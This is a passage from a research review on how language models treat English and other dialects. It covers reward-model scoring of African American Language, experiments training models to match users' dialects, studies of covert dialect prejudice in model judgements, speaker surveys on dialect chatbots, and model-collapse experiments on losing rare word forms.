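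Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) argue in *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?* that the whole development process favours American English over British, and note that "English (US)" is often the most prominent language setting. In OLMo-2-7B, matching of British spelling fell by two-thirds.

### How reward models score dialect

In 2024, Ryan, Held and Yang reported in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that preference tuning affected English dialects unequally. Their finding left open whether the separate reward models that some developers still train contributed to the disparity.

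*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). The researchers took 1,843 requests from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to convert the requests and answers into AAL. A reward model is correct when it gives the better answer a higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the AAL versions, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

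Some of the errors could matter in practice. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model gave a refusal the higher score, but when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the higher score went to an answer that supplied a PIN. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn to be less careful with AAL speakers, a separate problem from answering them in Standard English.

#### Machine-made and human-written AAL

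Mire and colleagues tested whether the reward models penalised AAL itself by comparing scores for the same text in both varieties. On the machine-converted answers, all 17 models scored the standard version higher. The other comparison used 2,365 pairs, each matching AAL produced by people in tweets, other online text or transcribed speech with a human translation into the standard. On these pairs, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. The reward model tulu-2-dpo-7b scored the standard version about half a standard deviation higher on the machine-converted text, but scored the AAL higher by about the same amount on the human-produced text.

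The human-written pairs are mostly tweets with no request attached, whereas reward models normally score answers to requests. The converted text is in the right format but may not be realistic. AAL speakers judged the software's grammar changes acceptable at least 91 per cent of the time, but rated its respellings only three out of five for naturalness. Few people would write a long, structured answer about blood tests in respelled AAL, so a reward model might give it a low score because the text is odd.

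Many experiments on dialect rely on software that converts text using rules from the same atlas of English varieties. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) showed such text to native speakers, who often found it exaggerated or archaic. In one example, a language model using the atlas's rules wrote an Irish user's question as "Thou have any tips". Mire and colleagues' results on converted text are good evidence of how reward models score such text, but weaker evidence of how they score AAL.

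#### Whether reward models steer AAL speakers towards the standard

In a third test, Mire and colleagues gave the reward models requests in AAL, with answers in either AAL or Standard English. All 17 models scored the Standard English answers higher. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to answer AAL requests in Standard English.

The answers were again machine-converted, though, and the reward models scored such text lower regardless of the request. The preference for standard answers was slightly weaker after an AAL request than after a standard one in 13 of the 17 models. Most of the models may therefore have raised scores slightly for matching the user's variety, but far too little to offset the penalty for dialect.

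The ten reward models in Yang's study had no stable preference between standard English and AAL. On average, they favoured standard English for reasoning problems about algorithms and AAL for logic and planning, all by small margins. One base model favoured standard English but switched to favouring AAL after instruction tuning. It would be difficult to train a chatbot to stop using any variety with scores this inconsistent.

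Yang argues that disadvantages for dialect accumulate throughout training. They start before post-training, since nine base models assigned the actual next token in AAL problems, on average, about 57 per cent of the probability they assigned it in the standard versions. Splitting the text into single characters instead of the usual tokens did not remove the gap in accuracy, so the way models split dialect words can't be the whole cause. But Yang trained no models, so although the study shows disadvantages at several stages, it can't show that each stage adds to them.

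### Whether further training can bring dialect back

If models keep some ability to write dialect, developers might restore it by adding dialect to the post-training data. Kou and colleagues tried this with OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They created preference pairs for requests written in AAL or Singlish, with the preferred reply in the user's variety and the rejected reply in standard English. They then mixed these into 120,000 ordinary pairs.

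Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 such pairs had no detectable effect on features outside the training examples. Adding 60,000, a third of the total, raised matching but also made the model overuse dialect. In some runs its Singlish replies contained several times as many dialect features as the requests, and it began using dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

#### Calibrated pairs

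The researchers then designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs. For a user who writes in dialect, the preferred reply has about as much dialect as the request. The rejected reply is standard in some pairs and has dialect in every sentence in others. For a user who writes in Standard English, the preferred reply is standard and the rejected one is full of dialect. The table compares the results of adding 60,000 pairs of each kind.

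| Added pairs | Matching on features not in the pairs | Dialect features per 100 words for Standard English users | Singlish in replies, relative to the user's | AAL in replies, relative to the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard replies only | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dialect reply preferred to standard | 0.045 | 0.57 | 2.59 | 0.18 |
| Calibrated | 0.176 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

After training on the calibrated pairs, the model used dialect features that had not appeared in the pairs, but it did not use dialect with Standard English users. It also adapted more to Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, neither of which was in the added data. Its scores on an instruction-following test did not fall.

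The main benefit of the calibrated pairs was that they limited how much dialect the model used. When Kou and colleagues rebuilt the simpler pairs with the same software, those pairs increased matching about as much as the calibrated ones, but the model's Singlish replies contained ten times as much dialect as the requests.

The method is still far from ready. It failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set beforehand. The model's AAL replies had only about a sixth as much dialect as the users' requests, and it kept using some dialect when people explicitly asked for Standard English. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was below the researchers' minimum. A developer would also have to devote a third of its preference data to dialect, which seems unlikely for a general chatbot.

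#### Understanding dialect and producing it

*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding more dialect to pretraining would lead models to write in dialect. It continued the pretraining of three open models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 national varieties of English. The models still wrote almost no dialect, even after ordinary instruction tuning. Dialect appeared only when they were instruction-tuned on answers converted into a particular variety. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then changed which dialect features the models used, without adding much dialect overall.

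This is some evidence against the claim that exclusion from pretraining causes standardised output, but it isn't strong, because 20 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions in a full corpus and much of the added text was formal. A model with plenty of casual dialect in its original corpus might behave differently.

Human judges noticed a difference after dialect instruction tuning in two of the three varieties tested. Excluding ties, they judged the tuned model's replies more dialectal than the ordinary model's in 84 per cent of comparisons for Indian English and 87 per cent for Northern British English. For Australian English the figure was 48 per cent, no better than chance. Each variety had only two judges, who often disagreed.

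The researchers also tried rewarding the models directly for dialect. A classifier estimated how many of up to 135 dialect features each answer contained, and a higher count earned a higher reward. The method that raised this count most produced the answers that an AI judge rated least dialectal in all three varieties. Human judges also most often ranked another method first in each variety. A model can raise the count by writing "me core values" in an otherwise corporate sentence that doesn't sound like Yorkshire speech.

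Instruction tuning on dialect replies succeeded in *DiaLLM* but had no effect on matching in Kou and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because Kou and colleagues followed it with preference tuning on standard replies, which could have erased what the model had learned. They also had a harder goal. They wanted a model that would switch varieties according to the user, while Painter and colleagues trained each model to write one variety for everyone.

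#### Gains from small targeted datasets

Recognising which variety a reply belongs to takes much less data. Oh and colleagues generated conversations in nine national or regional varieties of English, including Nigerian, Philippine, Irish and Scottish English, and asked native linguists to check the conversion rules. They then trained Qwen3-8B to choose from a list the reply that suited the user's variety.

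With 1.2 per cent of the training data (roughly 4,400 examples), the model chose the correct reply 47 per cent of the time in short conversations. With 10 per cent (about 36,500 examples), it reached 93 per cent. The researchers built the test conversations around words that they had kept out of the training data, so the model was not just remembering them. However, the training and test conversations came from the same software, and choosing a reply from a list is much easier than writing one.

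The gains were smaller on text written by real people. On passages from six countries, the original model picked the correct variety from nine options 38.9 per cent of the time, and the trained model did so 58.3 per cent of the time. This is still a substantial improvement, and a small team could afford to produce that much training data. A chatbot that recognises Nigerian English might misunderstand fewer requests, even if it still answers in Standard English.

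Oh and colleagues also asked the linguists which features a chatbot should use in its own replies. They rejected up to 90 per cent of the grammatical features in the atlas, depending on the variety. All of them said that people often use "like" as a filler but that a chatbot should not. In a separate comparison, native speakers preferred replies limited to the approved features about 81 per cent of the time, and replies with the full range of users' features about 4 per cent of the time. Local spelling and vocabulary, such as "hot press" for a linen closet in Ireland, were more welcome. A convergence ratio of 1 would therefore be a poor target for a chatbot. Whether speakers want dialect replies at all is a separate question.

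## Tests of how models treat speakers, and surveys of what speakers want

A language model can harm people who write in a dialect by making more mistakes with their requests, as when a chatbot misinterprets one in Nigerian Pidgin. It can demean them by mocking their speech or depicting speakers of the dialect as ignorant. It can also bias decisions against them. For example, a model that an employer uses to sort job applications might rank one lower because the applicant wrote in dialect, and the applicant may never find out.

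These harms can occur separately. A model could understand every word of a letter in African American Language (AAL) and still recommend its writer for a worse job. A correct, polite answer in Standard English may not harm the person who asked in AAL, so standardised output alone is not evidence of unfair treatment.

### Worse service

In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) tested machine translation in 30 varieties of seven languages, including 16 of Arabic, and speech recognition in 33 varieties. Translation quality dropped more when systems translated into a dialect than when they translated from it into English. The researchers suggest that a system can handle some unfamiliar forms in its input, but writes the dominant variety by default.

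They then looked for what predicted how well the systems handled a dialect. The best predictor was how closely the dialect's vocabulary resembled that of the best-served variety of the same language. For translation into English, the correlation was 0.69, so similarity accounted for about half of the variation between dialects. The size and wealth of the population made little consistent difference, and the correlation with population for the same task was only −0.13.

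Kantharuban and colleagues infer that the systems had learned little from most dialects and did well on those that happened to resemble their training text. However, the performance gap varied so much between systems and tasks that the researchers could not predict how much dialect text would close it. Most of their economic figures cover whole countries, so the study can't show whether a poor region of a rich country gets worse service.

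Models can do far worse on smaller dialects than on English. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, tested 12 open models on 1,851 words from a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. The dictionary includes *Schimmes* ("hunger") and *Bitzelwasser* ("sparkling water"). The best model correctly defined about 116 of the words, or 6 per cent. When the researchers gave the definitions and asked for the dialect words, the best model produced about 28. With English words, the 12 models averaged 87 per cent on the first task and 59 per cent on the second.

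This test is harder than ordinary use. Each word appeared without a sentence around it, and a dictionary from 1966 probably contains words that few people in Mainz still use. The second task accepted only the dictionary's spelling, although speakers disagree on whether to call their dialect *Meenzerisch* or *Määnzerisch*. A comparison with Standard German words would also have been more informative than one with English, which dominates most training corpora. Still, a model that fails on more than 90% of the words is likely to misinterpret some ordinary sentences.

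### Which Nigerian Pidgin models write

A model may handle one written form of a language much better than another. To test this, Adelani and colleagues took 500 sentences from the Naija Wikipedia. Translators put them into English and then into the variety of Pidgin that the BBC uses. The researchers asked models to translate the English into each variety, with either no examples or a few sample translations, and compared the results with the human versions. The scores below measure how many sequences of letters and words two texts share, with 100 as a perfect match.

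| Text compared with the human version | BBC's variety | Naija |
|---|---|---|
| The English original, unchanged | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 83.1 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 67.8 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, five examples | 80.3 | 53.1 |

Adelani and colleagues conclude that the models operate in the BBC's variety, probably because there is more of it online. The first row of the table weakens part of their case. Untranslated English scores 22 points higher against the BBC's variety than against Naija because the BBC's variety is closer to English, and GPT-4o's scores without examples differ by almost the same amount.

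The effect of the examples is better evidence. Five examples raised GPT-4o's score by 8.3 points in the BBC's variety but by only 3.0 in Naija. GPT-4o's spelling supports the same conclusion. In one sentence meant to be in Naija, it wrote *money* and *different* where the Wikipedia text has *moni* and *difren*. With five examples, it switched to *moni* and *diffren*, but it wrote *becos*, as in the BBC-style translation, instead of Wikipedia's *bikos*. So GPT-4o could partly imitate the Wikipedia form, but it started from something closer to the BBC's.

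### How replies portray speakers

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, researchers asked speakers of ten varieties of English to rate ChatGPT's replies to messages in their own variety. The varieties were standard American and standard British English, plus African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. The raters judged 879 examples on five-point scales for qualities such as warmth, condescension and stereotyping.

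When GPT-3.5 simply answered the message, its replies to the eight other varieties scored 25 per cent higher for demeaning content than its replies to the two standards, 19 per cent higher for stereotyping, 15 per cent higher for condescension and 9 per cent lower for comprehension. These percentages are differences in average ratings, not in how often replies were demeaning. Some results went against the pattern. AAL speakers did not find the replies more stereotyping than speakers of the standards did, and raters of the non-American varieties generally found them more respectful.

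The messages came from different kinds of sources, which complicates the comparison. The standard messages were Reddit posts, the AAL messages were from social media, and the Nigerian and Indian English messages were personal letters. A letter might get a stiffer reply than a Reddit post, whatever variety it is written in. Each group also rated only replies to its own variety, and people in different countries may use a five-point scale differently.

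The researchers then told the models to match the style of each message. GPT-3.5's replies showed more stereotyping and less comprehension. GPT-4 understood the messages better and seemed warmer, but its imitations scored 18 per cent higher for stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. The increase was larger for the two standard varieties (39 per cent) than for the others (14 per cent), so GPT-4 seems to have caricatured speakers of standard and other varieties alike. The researchers did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, and its ordinary replies may have been better.

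### Decisions about people who write in dialect

Linguists have long studied prejudice by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this technique to text. Without mentioning race, they gave a model either a tweet in AAL, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", or a version of it in Standard American English. They measured how likely the model was to describe the writer as, for example, lazy or intelligent.

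The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, up to GPT-4. The models' associations with AAL were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in American studies since 1933. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", so a developer who checked only for open racism would have missed the negative associations with AAL.

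The bias also affected the models' decisions. They associated AAL writers most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and writers of Standard American English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In an imaginary trial where the text was the only evidence, they convicted the AAL writer 68.7 per cent of the time and the standard writer 62.1 per cent. When told that the person had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison 27.7 per cent of the time for the AAL writer and 22.8 per cent for the standard writer.

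A tweet should not be enough to convict anyone, but the models had no option to answer that it proved nothing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how many people it would hurt. Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. They concluded that a general bias against dialects or bad spelling could not explain the results.

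#### German dialects

A later study of German found larger effects. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects and paired each with a Standard German translation. They told ten models that one writer had produced the first text and another writer the second. The models then had to divide ten adjectives between the two writers. Five of the adjectives described a trait such as being uneducated and five described its opposite. The researchers calculated a score:

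bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1

If a model gives the dialect writer four "uneducated" words and one "educated" word, and gives the standard writer the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. An even split would score 0. GPT-5 Mini scored the maximum of 1.0 for education.

In another task, the models wrote short profiles of both people and then recommended them for different options, such as a stall hiring farm workers and one hiring psychiatrists. On decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, meaning it made the stereotypical choice more than 95 times in 100. Text with random errors produced a weaker bias than dialect on every trait except friendliness, so the models were not just reacting to apparent mistakes.

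Naming the dialect usually strengthened the bias, but Hofmann and colleagues found that naming a race made the models more complimentary. Bui and colleagues note that developers' safety work often covers racism and sexism but largely overlooks dialect.

Some of the associations are less unfair than others. German dialects are more common in the countryside, so a model that guesses a dialect writer lives in a village will often be right. Treating an encyclopedia article in Bavarian as a sign of poor education is much harder to justify, since people who write such articles in their spare time are probably not poorly educated.

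#### Straattaal

*Straattaal* ("street language") is a way of speaking that arose in multicultural Dutch cities. It mixes Dutch with words from Sranan (a creole of Suriname), Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. *Doekoe*, for example, means "money". *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* tested seven models on 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. The models had to assign each word to one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background.

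On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model always linked Straattaal to the migrant name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and the open model Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. The 83 Dutch participants in a parallel experiment also associated Straattaal with migrants, and the association was about as strong among those who used Straattaal themselves as among those who did not.

Straattaal did arise among migrants and their children, so the association partly reflects who uses it. The researchers also had the models rate both varieties from 0 to 100 on several qualities. Six of the seven models rated Straattaal more than 40 points lower than Standard Dutch for social class. But on whether the variety was good or bad, GPT-5.1 rated it only about 10 points lower and Claude about 6. The models rated Straattaal above Standard Dutch when the researchers told them to answer as Straattaal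 users. The study did not test decisions such as hiring, where associating a variety with low status could do harm even if the model did not rate the variety as bad.

### Whether the gaps shrink as models improve

Larger models generally understand dialect better. Hofmann and colleagues found that they were better at predicting AAL text. In the Mainz test, models with 4 to 8 billion parameters defined 2 to 3 per cent of the dialect words, while those with 70 billion or more defined about 5 to 6 per cent.

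The gap between dialect and standard can grow even when systems improve on both. In the translation tests, systems that did better on the standard variety tended to show a larger drop in quality from standard to dialect. For example, if a system's accuracy rises from 80 to 95 per cent in the standard and from 60 to 70 per cent in a dialect, dialect speakers get better service, but the gap widens from 20 to 25 percentage points.

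Prejudice did not decline with model size in these tests. Larger models showed more hidden prejudice against AAL than smaller ones. In the German decision task, Bui and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same family on dialect passages. The larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons where the difference was significant. Two large commercial models had the highest scores in the Straattaal study, although the researchers found no consistent pattern by number of parameters.

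One explanation is that a model has to recognise a dialect and know its reputation before it can apply a stereotype, and larger models know more about both. In the Straattaal study, however, the bias fell slightly when the researchers counted only the words that each model could explain correctly. This fits the explanation less well, because the bias should have risen if knowledge were the main cause.

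Training on human feedback did not remove the hidden prejudice either. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received such training, by rating the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Ratings for adjectives about African Americans by name rose from 0.22 to 1.05, but ratings for adjectives associated with AAL barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. They note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach models to treat AAL and standard speakers equally. Adding some might help, but they did not test this.

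The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The Straattaal researchers also allowed the models little or no reasoning before answering. A model that reasons at length might detect that it is judging people by their dialect, or it might only produce a longer justification for the same choice.

#### How far missing data explains the gaps

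Missing data is a good explanation for why systems perform poorly on some dialects. They do worse on dialects that differ most from well-resourced varieties, and the Mainz models had probably been trained on little text in the dialect. But missing data doesn't explain prejudice well, because a model has to learn prejudice from text in its corpus. Hofmann and colleagues trace the bias against AAL to the web, where people both write AAL and parody it.

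More dialect text should therefore make models work better for the dialect's speakers, but its effect on prejudice would depend on who wrote it. Parodies could strengthen a stereotype, while ordinary messages by doctors, teachers and builders who speak the dialect might weaken it. Researchers could check this by adding each kind of text to a training corpus and repeating the tests of jobs and adjectives.

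### What would count as fair

For decisions such as hiring, it is fairly clear that an application in dialect should do as well as one with the same content in the standard language. An employer could translate all applications into the standard language before a model scored them, but a model that misunderstands the dialect might introduce errors in the translation.

When a model answers questions, fairness could mean that its answers are equally accurate whatever variety the question is in. The model can still take dialect into account. Someone who asks in Nigerian Pidgin how to renew a passport probably wants the Nigerian procedure, and a model that uses this clue serves the person better. Equal accuracy also doesn't determine which variety the model should answer in, and speakers disagree about that.

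#### German dialect speakers

*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects or Low German, a regional language of northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands. The table shows how many would find various tools useful.

| Tool for the respondent's dialect | Would find it useful (%) |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71 |
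| Software that turns dialect speech into written Standard German | 61 |
| Software that turns dialect speech into written dialect | 58 |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52 |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48 |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34 |
| Spelling or grammar checker | 25 |

Respondents were more interested in tools that understand dialect than in tools that produce it, and many preferred speech over text. Several feared that a program would not reproduce their dialect accurately. Some objected to spellcheckers because they wanted their writing to show exactly how people talk where they live. 65 per cent opposed a standard spelling for their dialect.

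Opinions varied by region. In Switzerland, where people of all classes speak dialect, 87 per cent wanted assistants that understand it. Low German speakers were keener than most other respondents on spellcheckers and on chatbots that answer in their language.

The respondents were volunteers who heard about the survey through social media, mailing lists, heritage societies and word of mouth. About a third were active in preserving their dialect. These activists liked most of the tools more than the other respondents did, but leaving them out hardly changed the ranking. Dialect speakers who don't care about technology probably never saw the survey, so its percentages may be too high.

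Thirty-one per cent of respondents said they would use their dialect more often if suitable tools existed. Better tools could slow the loss of written dialect a little if these respondents did as they said, but survey respondents don't always do so.

#### African American users

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in seven situations, including customer service chat and text message autocomplete. Respondents could choose AAL, Standard American English, automatic matching of the user's variety, a switch that users control, or no preference. They tended to choose Standard American English for formal uses, especially email, and were more open to AAL in casual ones. Many wanted to control the switch themselves. Automatic matching was more acceptable for text messages than in the other situations.

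*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from an experiment with AAL speakers at an American university. Three language models took 100 existing conversations, in settings such as shops, clinics and schools, and rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium and heavy AAL. The raters were twelve students who had grown up with AAL and used it often. They scored the Standard English version best on every quality, and its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. Heavy AAL scored worst.

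The results were different for speech. Eight students who rated spoken versions preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice. The most successful combination was the African American voice with Standard English wording. A little AAL in the wording also made the chatbot seem warmer and more like the listener than the fully standard version did.

These groups are very small, and the models' AAL was flawed. The heavy version relied on respelling, averaging more than three respelled sounds per reply. The researchers had asked the models for the style of a middle-aged woman, but raters commented that most of them sounded like a young man.

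The researchers also rewrote only the chatbot's lines, so the person it was talking to still used Standard English. Many people would find it odd if a clinic's chatbot answered a patient in heavy AAL when the patient had not used any. The experiment therefore shows that these students disliked a chatbot that uses AAL with everyone, but they might have reacted differently to one that matched its user.

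People in both studies may want standard replies partly because they have learned to expect them. Finch and colleagues suggest that users are accustomed to technology that uses Standard English and might change their minds after more experience with other varieties. Sandoval and colleagues note that Black Americans have good reason to avoid AAL at work and at school, where using it may expose them to discrimination. Their answers may partly reflect that discrimination, but a developer who ignored them for this reason would be deciding on their behalf, which few of them asked for.

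### Imitation and consent

People object less to a model understanding a dialect than to a model writing it. A user who speaks AAL to a chatbot gains from being understood, whatever variety the answer is in. A model that writes AAL also represents other AAL speakers, who may never have used the model.

The case for imitation has grown stronger because models have become better at it. Sandoval and colleagues gave three models examples of AAL, along with the beginnings of tweets and of interview answers by Black Americans, and asked the models to continue them. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated the continuations from −2 to 2 without knowing which came from people. For the presence of AAL features, GPT-4o mini's interview continuations scored 1.18 and the real ones scored 0.18. On average, raters did not find the models' interview continuations mocking or offensive.

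A score so far above the human one could also be a sign of exaggeration. The averages hide some bad cases. In one continuation, Mixtral spelled "I" as "ah" and "my" as "mah" throughout, and a rater gave it the highest possible score for mocking. Llama 3's continuations of tweets scored 0.14 for mocking, while the real tweets scored −0.79.

Sandoval and colleagues think the benefits of seeing AAL represented outweigh these risks, provided that developers take precautions and users can choose. Speakers who rated ChatGPT's imitations were more divided. One Nigerian was "glad" that ChatGPT responded almost like people they knew, while an AAL speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing it. Another AAL speaker said that people adjust how they talk to suit their company, which a chatbot cannot do.

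A switch in the settings deals with part of the problem by letting users decide how a chatbot talks to them. But it doesn't give a community any control over how others use the chatbot's ability to write in its dialect, such as for advertisements or jokes. A developer could restrict those uses, but it would be hard to tell an outsider's joke from a speaker's. It is also unclear who could give permission on behalf of everyone who speaks a variety.

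Even people who want their variety in chatbots may disagree about its form. Adelani and colleagues interviewed two contributors to the Naija Wikipedia, who try to write as Nigerians speak and prefer words from Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba to ones understood across West Africa. The BBC writes for the whole region and prefers the widely understood words. A developer who offers a single "Pidgin" setting has to pick one form, and a model that just follows its training data will probably write more like the BBC.

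## Experiments on training with model-written text

Suppose people in Lagos ask a chatbot to write posts in Nigerian Pidgin, and it produces something close to the BBC's variety. They put the posts online, where a crawler collects them for the next model. The BBC's spellings are then more common in that model's training data than in the last one's, and Naija makes up a smaller share of the Pidgin. Researchers call the damage that such loops can do "model collapse". They study it by training each new model on the previous model's output, usually in standard English.

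### How chance removes rare forms

The simplest case is a model that copies frequencies exactly. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a particular dialect word, and the model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor to learn from. On average, one of them contains the word, but the number varies by chance. The probability that none does is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

In that case, the successor model gives the word a probability of zero and never writes it. The word can return only if someone adds human text that contains it.

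A word that survives the first round faces a similar risk in the next. The cumulative chance of losing the word is about 53 per cent after two rounds and 84 per cent after ten. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that such a chain always ends with a single form if it runs long enough. Each form's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so a form that starts at 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of eventually disappearing.

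With a larger sample of 10,000 sentences, the chance of losing the word in the first round falls to about 1 in 22,000. But large collections also contain rare words, and any word that occurs just once has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a new sample of the same size. Small varieties are at greater risk because more of their ordinary vocabulary is this rare in the available text.

Real models can lose rare words more slowly or more quickly than this one. A model that learned a word in pretraining may still be able to generate it after a round of training in which the word never appeared. But developers often set models to favour likelier words when generating text, so a rare word can disappear faster than it would by chance alone.

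### From one pass to nine generations

Rare forms can disappear even when no model is trained on model-written text. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained three translation systems on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then had each system translate the English sentences from those pairs. This was an easy test because the systems had already seen a human translation of every sentence. The table shows how often each French form of "president" appeared.

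| French text | *président* | *présidents* | *présidente* | *présidentes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93,774 | 2,029 | 1,490 | 8 |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 2,019 | 496 | 1 |
| Older neural system | 95,272 | 2,039 | 291 | 0 |
| Transformer, the design behind most chatbots | 92,946 | 1,952 | 617 | 0 |

The English word doesn't show gender, so the systems often had to guess, and the masculine was usually more likely to be right. Eight examples of *présidentes* are too few to prove much, but the count of the singular *présidente* also fell by more than half in every system. Vanmassenhove later presented the loss of *présidentes* as an effect of repeated training in a position paper, but in this experiment it happened after a single pass. The Transformer translated best and also kept the most variety on most measures, so the loss may be smaller in better systems.

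Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and had it continue each passage. They trained the next model on those continuations, and so on for nine generations. When the later models trained only on generated text, they became worse at predicting real Wikipedia passages. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text.

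The output became strange as well as repetitive. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers generated text with a method that searches for the most likely continuation, which would discard unusual wording even in the first round. They point out that improbable events often matter to marginalised groups, but they did not measure any group's language.

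#### Words, sentence structure and meaning

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured which kinds of variety disappear. They trained a somewhat larger version of the same model to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. The first model learned from human text, and each of the next five learned only from the previous model's output. The table shows the results for stories, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher means more varied.

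| Measure | Human stories | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 2.23 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Different three-word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Most of the drop in the variety of words and word sequences came when the first model, trained on human stories, wrote its own. Later rounds added relatively little to that loss. Variety in sentence structure fell mainly in the later rounds, and variety of meaning hardly changed.

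Dialects differ from the standard largely in form, so this pattern is a worse sign for them than for the knowledge they carry. For example, a model could still describe how to steal a pig's head long after it had stopped writing *wennsd*.

Guo and colleagues also tried two more realistic versions of the story experiment. In one, they added fresh human stories in every round, about one for every four model-written stories, which barely slowed the decline in variety. In the other, they removed the 20% of the model's output that a classifier rated least acceptable as English, and variety fell faster. A classifier like that might also reject dialect sentences, but the experiment did not include any.

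Guo and colleagues found that human text helped only slightly, while Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of it prevented most of the damage. Both findings can be true because a model can predict text well on average, which Shumailov and colleagues measured, and still write with little variety, which Guo and colleagues measured.

### Whether keeping the human text is enough

New web pages add to the older human-written text rather than replacing it, so developers can train on both. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size for training the next. Each model was worse than the last at predicting stories like the originals when the new stories replaced the old ones, but the models did equally well or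 better when the new stories were added to the old ones.

The researchers explain the difference with a simplified statistical model. If each round's text replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If the text accumulates, the new material is a shrinking share of the total and each round adds less:

- replacing: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit
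- accumulating: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 1.65

More text alone does not explain the benefit. When the researchers replaced the original stories with a growing number of new ones from the latest model, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

This is good evidence that chatbots in general won't become useless, but weak evidence about rare forms. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories for readers of kindergarten age, so there were few unusual words to lose. The test also measured how well the models predicted text on average, which would hardly change if a model forgot one word in 10,000. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data kept the main differences between people but stopped producing details such as glasses.

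Accumulation also does not keep rare words from becoming rarer. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 human sentences, one of which contains a dialect word, and nine successive models each add 1,000 sentences without it. The word is still in the corpus, but it now appears in 1 in 10,000 sentences instead of 1 in 1,000. A developer who then trains on a filtered sample could easily miss it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that much of the dispute comes from inconsistent definitions. Across 28 papers, they found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. One is a catastrophic fall in average performance, which they do not expect because developers keep their human text and continue to improve its quality. Another is the disappearance of rare data. They expect some of this loss, but consider its extent and speed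 unclear. They add that researchers have studied the effect of accumulation only on average error, so the most reassuring experiments do not measure the loss of rare data, which matters most for dialects.

They also estimate how long total collapse would take in the simple copying model. The number of rounds grows with the amount of text, and there are roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, so people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a collapse. This estimate is for the time until only one form is left, but the rarest words would start to disappear in the first round.

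### Tests on larger models and other languages

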